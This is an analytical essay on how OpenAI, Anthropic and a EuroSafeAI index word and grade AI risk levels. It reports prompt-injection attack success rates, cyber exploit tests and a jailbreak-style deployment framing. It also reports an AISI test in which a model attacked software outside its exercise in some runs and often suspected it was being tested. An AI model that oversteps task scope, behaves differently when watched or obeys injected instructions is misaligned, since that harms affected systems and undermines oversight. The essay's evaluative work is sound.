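ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, was the first model OpenAI treated as High as a precaution. OpenAI said at launch that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Before treating any model as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" that level. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first it then treated as High in cybersecurity.

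Descriptions of a High rating, including OpenAI's own, easily leave out that it was precautionary. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) went back to saying that the company had been "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

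Astra's biology results show why OpenAI might hesitate between the two. OpenAI used four tests for High and counted three as above their indicative thresholds. One of these is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training cannot hide a capability, which raises the score to 90%. The two figures imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so leaving out the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either adjustment puts the score above the threshold, but with neither, only two of the four tests would be above theirs.

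OpenAI also suspects that two of the three passing tests are too easy for current models. A more basic problem is that the High threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools of 2021, whereas the tests compare the model's answers with those of experts. A model could beat experts at written questions and still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory. OpenAI says that laboratory studies with people may change its conclusion.

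OpenAI also keeps using the three phrases for different lengths of time. It replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm finding on Astra's cyber capability after 25 days. In biology, it was still using "treating as" 14 months after ChatGPT agent, so a precautionary level can remain indefinitely without anyone confirming the capability.

In August, while still uncertain whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) repeated that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller-scale work continued, and the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it named Astra Critical. Unless the new controls counted as the missing Critical standard, this conflicts with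 OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt development. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they did, because OpenAI describes the controls in general terms. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached this level.

### The evidence that Astra is Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI warns that memory may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws.

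OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

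Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The case for Critical is strong but not conclusive. The definition requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI describes two. It says its experts supervised "several" such evaluations, so readers cannot know whether Astra failed at others. OpenAI withholds the names of the products to protect people who haven't updated them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Irregular's result is evidence against a Critical rating, although Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly.

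OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for its biology tests, but the text of the card gives none for Critical in cybersecurity. So even the definite finding that Astra "meets" Critical involves some judgement about how much evidence is enough.

OpenAI's plain-language descriptions don't make the boundary clearer. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as including the ability to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in "well-defended systems". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Critical means that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The Critical description adds "many" and the absence of step-by-step human guidance, but a hurried reader could easily take the two descriptions for the same level.

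### What "Critical" describes

Astra is Critical because of what it can do "with the right tools and access", and ordinary users don't have that access. In OpenAI's tests with the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw by attacking it. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for verified people who defend computer systems. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission against themselves, it completed 7.4% of requests with the default safeguards and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue still limits Astra, which fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests under that setting.

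The capability level is the same in each of these settings, although the help that a user gets varies enormously. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* that the paper's cyber benchmark results come from Daybreak Blue rather than the default product, so they do not measure the public version of Astra.

The level still matters to people who will never use Daybreak Blue. A thief who stole the model could remove its outer safeguards, someone might find a way around them, or the model could act harmfully inside OpenAI without any malicious user. Because of these risks, a Critical level triggers protections during development. The rating does not by itself mean that an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber can now break into a power station.

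The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests models in a third configuration. It measures cyber capability by placing models in simulated networks, and it "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers", according to a statement quoted in the software developer Simon Willison's post about such tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and other models. A model without these outer filters may still refuse some requests because of its training, so it differs from both the public product and a version that never refuses. AISI stressed that the configurations it had tested were not commercially available, according to SecurityBrief UK.

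AISI also tested Astra's tendencies rather than its capabilities. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation and watched whether the model attacked open-source software outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI does not mention classifiers in its account of this test, so readers of the card alone can't tell which safeguards were on. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

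### How the press reported the levels

Reports in August preserved the uncertainty well. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, kept "may" in the headline and explained that the evaluations were preliminary. He also wrote that OpenAI had "classified" earlier models at the High threshold, which follows OpenAI's own post but omits that this was a precaution. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) kept "cannot rule out" and "capability level", but wrongly listed persuasion among the framework's categories more than a year after OpenAI had removed it.

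Once OpenAI had made a firm finding, reports could no longer err by omitting its uncertainty, but some described capability as risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) said that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk". ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, placed Astra at the "highest cybersecurity risk level". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* called Critical a "threat level". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly used the term "capability threshold" and included the condition about tools and access.

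Writing "risk" instead of "capability" is understandable, because OpenAI's 2023 framework did rate risk and the company still defines each capability threshold by the risk it could lead to. Axios and Android Central also gave readers enough information to avoid the worst misunderstanding. The Axios headline is about limits on access, and Android Central explains that the released version blocks exploit creation. But Android Central's summary also lists Astra's perfect ExploitBench score without saying that users of the released version could not expect the same result.

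OpenAI did not issue an overall rating, so reporters did not have to explain how it came from one category, a detail they could get wrong when covering GPT-4o. All six reports name cybersecurity. This is good evidence for giving each category its own level, though six reports is a small sample and cybersecurity was the obvious news.

### Precaution and its price

Separate levels for each category are clearly better for readers. Under the old rule, which took the highest category level as the overall rating, Astra would have had a single rating of Critical. Now a hospital worried about computer attacks and a biologist worried about pathogens can each find the relevant level, and both can see that Astra did not reach High for self-improvement.

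High and Critical are harder to interpret when a company assigns them as a precaution. Suppose extra safeguards cost a company 1 unit, and releasing a High model without them would cost 10. The safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds 10%, so the company will treat some models as High even though they probably aren't. This is reasonable, but the label then reflects the company's costs as well as the model's capability. If the harm were 100 units, any chance above 1% would justify the same label.

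Whether a model has reached High or is only being treated as High hardly matters for choosing safeguards, since it should get the same protection either way. The difference does matter when people use the levels to measure progress. OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and named one Critical in September, but the rise from High to Critical may not have taken seven months. It was faster if GPT-5.3-Codex had not yet reached High, and slower if an earlier model had reached it unnoticed.

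OpenAI's High label can cover a wide range of capability. OpenAI treats both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High in cybersecurity and found both to be below Critical. On the test built from recent flaws, Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never did. Because OpenAI can apply the label without establishing that a model has reached High, Luna could be well below that level. OpenAI could remove most of the ambiguity by writing "High (precautionary)" wherever it gives the level, including in its summaries.

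## Anthropic's safety levels and risk judgements

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assigns them AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL is a set of safeguards, so it differs from OpenAI's High and Critical labels despite looking similar. When Anthropic releases a model under ASL-3, readers learn which protections it has but can only infer how dangerous Anthropic thinks it is. Anthropic also describes risk in words such as "very low", which are closer to an overall risk rating.

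### What a safety level names

The levels are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks. A model that crosses one of the policy's capability thresholds needs stronger safeguards. A model crosses the ASL-3 weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists protections against this danger, including real-time conversation filters, bounties for people who find flaws, and security against model theft.

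According to Samadi's comparison of system cards, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not determined that the model definitely had. Samadi approves of this because the uncertainty affected the release decision, whereas in many AI documents it appears only as a closing caveat. An ASL-3 label, like OpenAI's precautionary High ratings, can therefore mean either that a model crossed the threshold or that the developer could not rule it out.

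Some of Anthropic's tests have two cut-offs to allow for uncertainty. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a score below 50% on long virology tasks is evidence that a model has not reached the ASL-3 threshold, and a score above 80% is evidence that it has. A model that scores in between needs more testing.

A safety level names a set of safeguards, but it is easy to mistake for a danger score because the number rises with the capabilities that call for protection. In his review *Claude Opus 4.6*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called Claude Opus 4.6 "an ASL-3 model", as if the level were a property of the model. Anthropic's own wording encourages this reading, since its Sonnet 4.6 card refers to "ASL-4 threat actors", which applies the level to attackers rather than safeguards.

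Readers who treat ASL-3 as a score will also overestimate what it covers. When Sonnet 4.6 was released in February 2026, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at any safety level, so the model's close-to-maximum results on Anthropic's cyber tests could not have changed its level. A security team therefore can't use the ASL-3 label to judge how well the model can hack.

### How Claude Sonnet 4.6 got its level

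Anthropic chose Sonnet 4.6's safeguards mainly by comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model Anthropic had just released. The policy allows a shorter "preliminary assessment" for a model that is not "notably more capable" than one Anthropic has already assessed. Anthropic ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming or human uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help. Sonnet 4.6 generally scored no higher than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic released it with the same ASL-3 safeguards.

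This is reasonable evidence that Sonnet 4.6 was no more dangerous than Opus 4.6, but it does not show how dangerous Opus 4.6 was. If Anthropic underestimated the risk from Opus 4.6, the error would have carried over to its assessment of Sonnet 4.6.

As a precaution, Anthropic tested several versions of Sonnet 4.6 from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It reported the highest score any version achieved on each dangerous-capability test. The released version's scores did not differ significantly from these.

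Anthropic was less careful in describing the comparison. It says in one passage that Sonnet 4.6 scored no higher than Opus 4.6 on "the majority" of tests, and in another that Sonnet 4.6 performed below previously released models in all the weapons evaluations. The detailed results contradict the second claim. On one virology task, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.84, above the 0.80 cut-off, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, just below it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and generally weaker model, scored 0.89. Differences of a few points on this task probably mean little, but someone who read only the summary would not know that Sonnet 4.6 had outscored Opus 4.6.

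The comparison was harder for AI research. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Sonnet 4.6 passed most of the tests that Anthropic used to rule this ability out, so those tests were no longer strong evidence that the model lacked it. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of the threshold, partly because it was generally weaker than Opus 4.6, but applied the AI R&D-4 safeguards anyway.

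Mowshowitz writes in the first part of his review that Anthropic relied on a survey of its employees to judge Opus 4.6 after the tests stopped being useful. The judgement about Sonnet 4.6 therefore rests partly on staff opinions about Opus 4.6. Those employees know the work better than almost anyone, so their opinions are useful, but they are not independent and outsiders cannot easily check what they report.

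### Prompt injection with and without safeguards

The Sonnet 4.6 card also shows how much a result can depend on which mitigations are active. Anthropic tested the model against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in content that a model processes for a user, such as a web page or an email. The tests used Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that adapts its attacks as it goes. The table gives the attack success rates when Sonnet 4.6 was operating a computer through its screen and when it was writing code. Extended thinking lets the model spend longer reasoning about a task.

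| Setting | One attempt, no safeguards | One attempt, safeguards | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 200 attempts, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, extended thinking | 12.0% | 8.0% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| Computer use, standard thinking | 14.4% | 8.6% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding, standard thinking | 0.1% | 0.04% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

The 200-attempt figures give the share of attack goals for which at least one of 200 attempts worked, not the share of attempts that succeeded. If every attempt on every goal had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts per goal would almost certainly achieve every goal. With safeguards on, the attacks failed on half of the goals, so the weakness must be concentrated in the other half.

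In computer use with extended thinking, the safeguards seem to help against a single attempt, but over 200 attempts the figure rises from 42.9% to 50.0% with safeguards. This increase is probably noise. Every 200-attempt figure in Anthropic's full computer-use table is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 goals. If so, the increase is a difference of one goal, from six to seven. The table covers four models in two thinking modes, and safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure in the other seven cases.

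But the fall from 12.0% to 8.0% is a poor guide to the danger from a persistent attacker, who does not stop after one try. Someone choosing a model to operate a computer unattended should pay more attention to the 50.0%, while someone using it only for coding with extended thinking could look at the row of zeros. (Anthropic read the zeros as a reason to find stronger attackers.)

Safeguards made a bigger difference when the user had bad intentions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 4.6 refused 79% of malicious requests without extra safeguards and 99% after Anthropic added instructions and a reminder to consider whether files were malicious. Samadi warns that people who see only the result with safeguards may credit the model with safety that comes partly from the system around it.

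### CB-1 and CB-2

In its later 2026 cards, Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.

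Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2. The CB-1 finding is precautionary, since Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes. The wording then became firmer and softer again within weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 went back to "treat". (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.)

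The evidence that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2 is thin. On a virology test with images, it scored 59%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On a task of predicting how RNA sequences would behave and designing new ones, its average performance beat the 75th percentile of 57 people from the field. It did about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better, on automated tests.

Anthropic nevertheless ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5, partly because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. The first time, it gave up on avoiding the similar protein and produced 17 unranked designs. The second time, it produced nothing. Anthropic says that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

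Three runs are very few, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done such experiments at scale. The models also worked alone, whereas CB-2 is about what a skilled team could do with a model's help. A team could tell Opus 5 to stop checking and get on with the designs. Opus 5's poor result is therefore weaker evidence about how well it would assist a team than about how well it does research alone.

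Anthropic's judgement of chemical risk has even less evidence behind it than its judgement of biological risk. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons on Opus 5, and all five of the tests it lists concern biology. It relies on monitoring and filters for chemical risks.

Readers also can't infer a model's safeguards from the thresholds. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are both designated CB-1 but not CB-2, yet Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as the older Opus 4.8 and gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it uses for Fable. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz had already asked why Fable needed stronger biology filters if Opus 5 did not.

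The thresholds can also change. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Comparing these findings across the year therefore requires checking which version of the threshold Anthropic applied.

### Can risk rise one small step at a time?

Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6, Opus 5 with Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Each comparison may be sound on its own, but small increases in risk could add up unnoticed over a series of them (the "boiling frog" objection).

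One reply is that Anthropic usually compares a new model with its most capable model rather than with the previous release. If no new model exceeds that model, capability does not climb gradually. A model that does exceed it should get a fuller assessment, since Anthropic says it may leave out costly methods such as uplift trials for models that do not.

This works only if Anthropic can tell when a new model is more capable than all earlier ones. On its general capability index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Opus 5's score was the highest Anthropic had measured, but the difference was well within the margin of error, so Anthropic did not count it as a frontier model. Six gains of that size would add 4.8 points, which is more than the 4.1 points between Opus 5's score and the bottom of its margin of error. A real increase could therefore build up through steps that are each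 too small to detect, unless Anthropic also compares new models with much older ones.

Fixed thresholds are a better defence because they do not change when a new model comes out. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, is met if models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. For the latter, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace. But Opus 5 beat the top human performance thresholds on all but two of the tasks in Anthropic's research suite, so Anthropic no longer relies on that suite. It relies mostly on its staff's experience with the model, along with internal measures that, for competitive reasons, it publishes only in part. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison with Mythos 5 but complains that Anthropic is "going on vibes" about autonomy.

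He also says the comparison holds only if Opus 5's lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. They could, because if a model is as capable as its predecessor but costs half as much, misusers can make twice as many attempts for the same money.

The most direct reply to the objection is to estimate total risk each time. According to Samadi, Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to address the absolute risk that remains after mitigation. These reports cover Anthropic's models together, and the system cards published between them explain whether a new model changes the assessment. This approach could reveal a gradual rise that no single comparison picks up, but whether it does depends on how precisely Anthropic describes the total.

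### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic described risk in the following words during 2026.

| Date | Model | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | Harmful actions by the model itself, not deliberate misuse by people |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | "low given our current mitigations" | Catastrophic risks from weapons, automated AI research and misalignment |
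| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models | Alignment risk |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | "very low", but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview | Alignment risk |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" | Catastrophic harm from misalignment |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | "low" | Catastrophic harm from misalignment |

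Anthropic's May and June ratings cover different risks, which is why risk appears to fall in June if one reads only the key words. In May, Anthropic (2026) summed up three kinds of catastrophic risk from Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 used "very low" only for alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The key words alone would then suggest that risk rose again in September.

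In the same card, Anthropic describes Opus 5's catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low but still not negligible", even with its safeguards in place. So "very low" is not an overall rating for Opus 5 either. If a model's overall rating were its highest rating in any risk category, Opus 5's would be at least "low".

Anthropic kept the rating "very low" even as its assessment of the risk rose. It used the phrase for Opus 4.6 in its February report on sabotage, and again for Opus 5, while saying that the risk was now higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. Anthropic disclosed the increase in the body of the Opus 5 card but left it out of the executive summary, which says only that alignment risk is "very low". OpenAI similarly dropped the qualifier from "borderline medium".

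By September, Anthropic had also changed its risk rating to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". More uncertainty can raise a risk estimate even if the models have not become worse. For example, if Anthropic had put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000, and the incidents led it to consider one in 1,000 and one in 100 equally likely, its average estimate would rise to 5.5 in 1,000.

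The change therefore had nothing to do with Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later. Anthropic says its assessment for that model "remains" low. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had the best results of any so far on the company's automated alignment test. A customer who picked Opus 5 because "very low" sounds safer than "low" would be comparing assessments from before and after the incidents. Anthropic would probably have used "low" for Opus 5 too if it had released the model in September.

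The "low" rating for misalignment risk also doesn't cover misuse. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests of the models in the company's tests of AI agents. This is compatible with a low risk of misalignment, because a model that obeys a criminal may be doing what its user wants.

Anthropic does not attach a probability to "low" or "very low" in these cards. The headings of the August *Risk Report* give the claims behind its misalignment judgement, also in words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Reading these as 2% and 60% gives a risk of 0.8% from this route, while reading them as 5% and 50% gives 2.5%, about three times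 as much.

By 2 October, Anthropic (2026) had also listed a system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to Opus 5.5, on its Transparency Hub. The hub condenses each card into a short summary, so readers can also encounter a judgement there without its conditions.

### What outsiders checked

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Opus 5. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA task, and AISI tested the model's cyber capabilities and contributed to the alignment assessment. Anthropic names Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators that tested Opus 5.5 before release.

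METR (2026) looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic says external testing was consistent with its own finding on AI research.

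METR's external support does not cover the "low" risk rating. METR did not assess whether Opus 5.5 was aligned or try to verify whether it complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Tested by METR" and "low risk" both accurately describe Opus 5.5, but combining them in one sentence would suggest that METR had confirmed the rating.

METR worked without payment, which removes one common reason to doubt an outside assessment. It drafted its summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers cannot tell from the published summary whether Anthropic changed anything. METR could show this by publishing its first draft alongside the final text.

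## The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index and its letter grades

The Systemic Risk Index is a public dashboard that gives AI models and their developers letter grades from F- to A+. Anyone can trace a grade back to test scores and change some of the settings behind it, whereas Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" rest largely on the company's own judgement. Emmerson and colleagues presented the index in September 2026. EuroSafeAI, which runs it, is a nonprofit research organisation led by Zhijing Jin, according to the group's *Multi-Agent AI Safety for Democracy*.

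### What goes into a grade

The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They sorted the benchmarks into the four systemic risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

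The published company scores match averages that weight tests equally within each category and the four categories equally in the overall score. The table shows three of the nine companies.

| Category | Graded tests | Weight of each test in the overall score | Anthropic | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2 | 12.5% | A- (85.7) | B- (60.9) | F (9.4) |
| Cyber offence | 3 | 8.3% | B (73.3) | C (52.3) | F (10.2) |
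| Loss of control | 1 | 25% | B+ (75.4) | C (52.9) | D- (25.2) |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 2.3% | C+ (59.8) | D+ (37.4) | D (26.7) |
| Overall | 17 | | B+ (73.5) | C (50.9) | F+ (17.9) |

A quarter of the overall grade comes from one questionnaire, in which the model chooses between fixed answers about whether it wants power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. The questionnaire counts 11 times as much as any single manipulation test, but it is rather weak evidence, because a model's answers about power may not match what it does when it has access to a computer.

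Google's B- for CBRN weapons averages two very different results. Its models scored 97.2 on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, but only 24.6 on SOSBench, where the requests are specific enough for the answers to be useful in practice. The SOSBench score is therefore more relevant to the risk from a serious attacker.

The manipulation category covers a lot besides manipulation. Some of its tests ask a model to persuade people for an unethical purpose or to produce harmful political content. Others measure the model's opinions of political leaders, or whether it notices that a famous quotation is attributed to the wrong person. On two tests, a model scores low if it endorses limits on human rights, although the European Convention on Human Rights permits some limits on free expression. Artificial Analysis left manipulation and bias out of its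 Safety Index because the correct response is often a matter of judgement. None of the 11 tests measures how far a model shifts people's opinions, which OpenAI measured for GPT-4o.

The dashboard also displays three "diagnostic" tests that do not affect the grades. One consists of multiple-choice questions about making weapons, and a model loses marks for answering correctly. Every company scored below 10. If this test counted, Anthropic's CBRN score would fall from 85.7 (A-) to 59.8 (C+). An A- therefore means the models usually refuse to help with such weapons, even though they can correctly answer many questions about making them.

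Another diagnostic test consists of legitimate security questions that a model ought to answer. Anthropic scored lowest, at 54.6, and Mistral highest, at 98.8. The ranking on this test is the reverse of the overall ranking, except for three companies in the middle that scored within about a point of each other. Emmerson and colleagues exclude the test because refusing legitimate questions is not a systemic risk. That is reasonable for a risk grade, but a security team choosing a model needs to know about the refusals. Artificial Analysis includes them in its score.

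The company grades also depend on which models the researchers tested. Meta's D+ comes from Llama 4 Maverick and the small Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Meta already had a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, which ranked fifth among the leading models listed on Artificial Analysis's general capability index. Anthropic's B+ comes from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which was its most capable model.

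### What the letters mean

Emmerson and colleagues do not state the cut-offs for the letter grades, but nearly all the published grades fit 15 equal bands of about 6.7 points. B+ would then run from 73.3 to 80. Anthropic's overall score is just inside that band and gets a B+, while its cyber score is 0.2 points lower and gets a B.

Equal bands are easy to understand, but they aren't tied to any amount of harm. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 80 is safe enough to release. A parent or journalist will probably read a B+ as a good mark, as it is in school. On this index, a B+ can mean that, for a substantial share of dangerous requests, the model gave a harmful answer at least once.

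A few months earlier, EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) used the same letters with different cutoffs. It gave an A from 80, a B from 65, a C from 50 and a D below 50, so a score of 62, which is a B- on the new scale, was a C. The certificate also covered different subjects: human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful requests.

In April, EuroSafeAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 88, the average of four narrower scores. By June the score was 81, the average of three. Both versions of the page were labelled "Last updated: Q1 2026" and gave the model an A, so neither the date nor the letter grade reflected the change.

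### Six versions of every question

In the first of the evaluation's three stages, the researchers give each model the original question. They leave this baseline result out of the grade because the question and a good answer to it may have been in the model's training data.

They then test four variations that should keep the harm the same:

- a paraphrase in different words
- a change of register, from formal to casual or the other way round
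- a new framing, such as asking for a list of the steps required
- a follow-up that asks the model whether it is sure and tells it to reconsider

In the last stage, the researchers place the request in a simulated deployment. Hermes 4 70B, which they chose partly because it rarely refuses, writes a user message, background documents and instructions for an imaginary AI product. The instructions can run to 1,000 words and the documents to 1,500.

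Rewording alone moved no model's average score by more than 3.5 points from its baseline, so there is little sign that models did well merely by recognising the original questions. The simulated deployments changed scores much more. Qwen 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original questions, 81.2 to 79.9, but far lower in the simulated deployments, 64.3 to 88.1.

One published example makes it harder to say why the deployments matter. Llama 4 Maverick refused when plainly asked to create an AI that produces propaganda against feminist movements. It agreed when it was playing a communications system and the user claimed to be advising a government. But it was also told to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints". The researchers had told Hermes not to write any rules of conduct, because such rules would influence the result. Telling a model it has no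 ethical constraints also influences the result, so Maverick may have been responding to that line rather than to the realistic setting.

### Average and worst-case scores

Readers can switch the dashboard between two ways of combining the results. The average view uses the answers to all the variations and the simulated deployment. The worst-case view averages the model's lowest scores, one from each item. The letters below come from applying the equal bands to individual models' scores.

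| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 (A) | 73.1 (B) | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 (A-) | 65.4 (B-) | 18.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 (B) | 50.3 (C) | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 (B) | 35.8 (D+) | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 (B-) | 30.8 (D) | 29.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 (C-) | 16.2 (F+) | 28.6 |

Across all 18 models, the fall ranged from 14 to 37 points. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have almost the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is over 14 points lower. Llama's good and bad answers are spread over more items, so a user who rephrases a request is more likely to get a harmful answer.

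Some of the fall would occur even if wording made no difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing each harmful request, independently each time, and scores 100 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Its average score would be 90, but its worst-case score would be 59, because the chance of refusing all five scored versions of a request is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 89.9 but had a higher worst-case score of 73.2, probably because its failures were concentrated on particular requests.

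A worst-case score also depends on the number of attempts, because it is the score of the worst of five answers. Adding another rewording could not raise any model's worst-case score and would probably lower most of them. Although a determined attacker can try hundreds of times, the worst-case score is still a better guide to deliberate misuse than the average.

### How reliable is the grading?

Software marks the responses where a benchmark has a fixed answer or rule. For the rest, two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, separately apply the benchmark's marking guide.

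Emmerson and colleagues compared these judges with two people who marked a sample of the same answers without seeing the other marks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 between the two people, 0.78 between people and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 0.79 between people and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so replacing a human marker with an AI seems to reduce accuracy only slightly overall.

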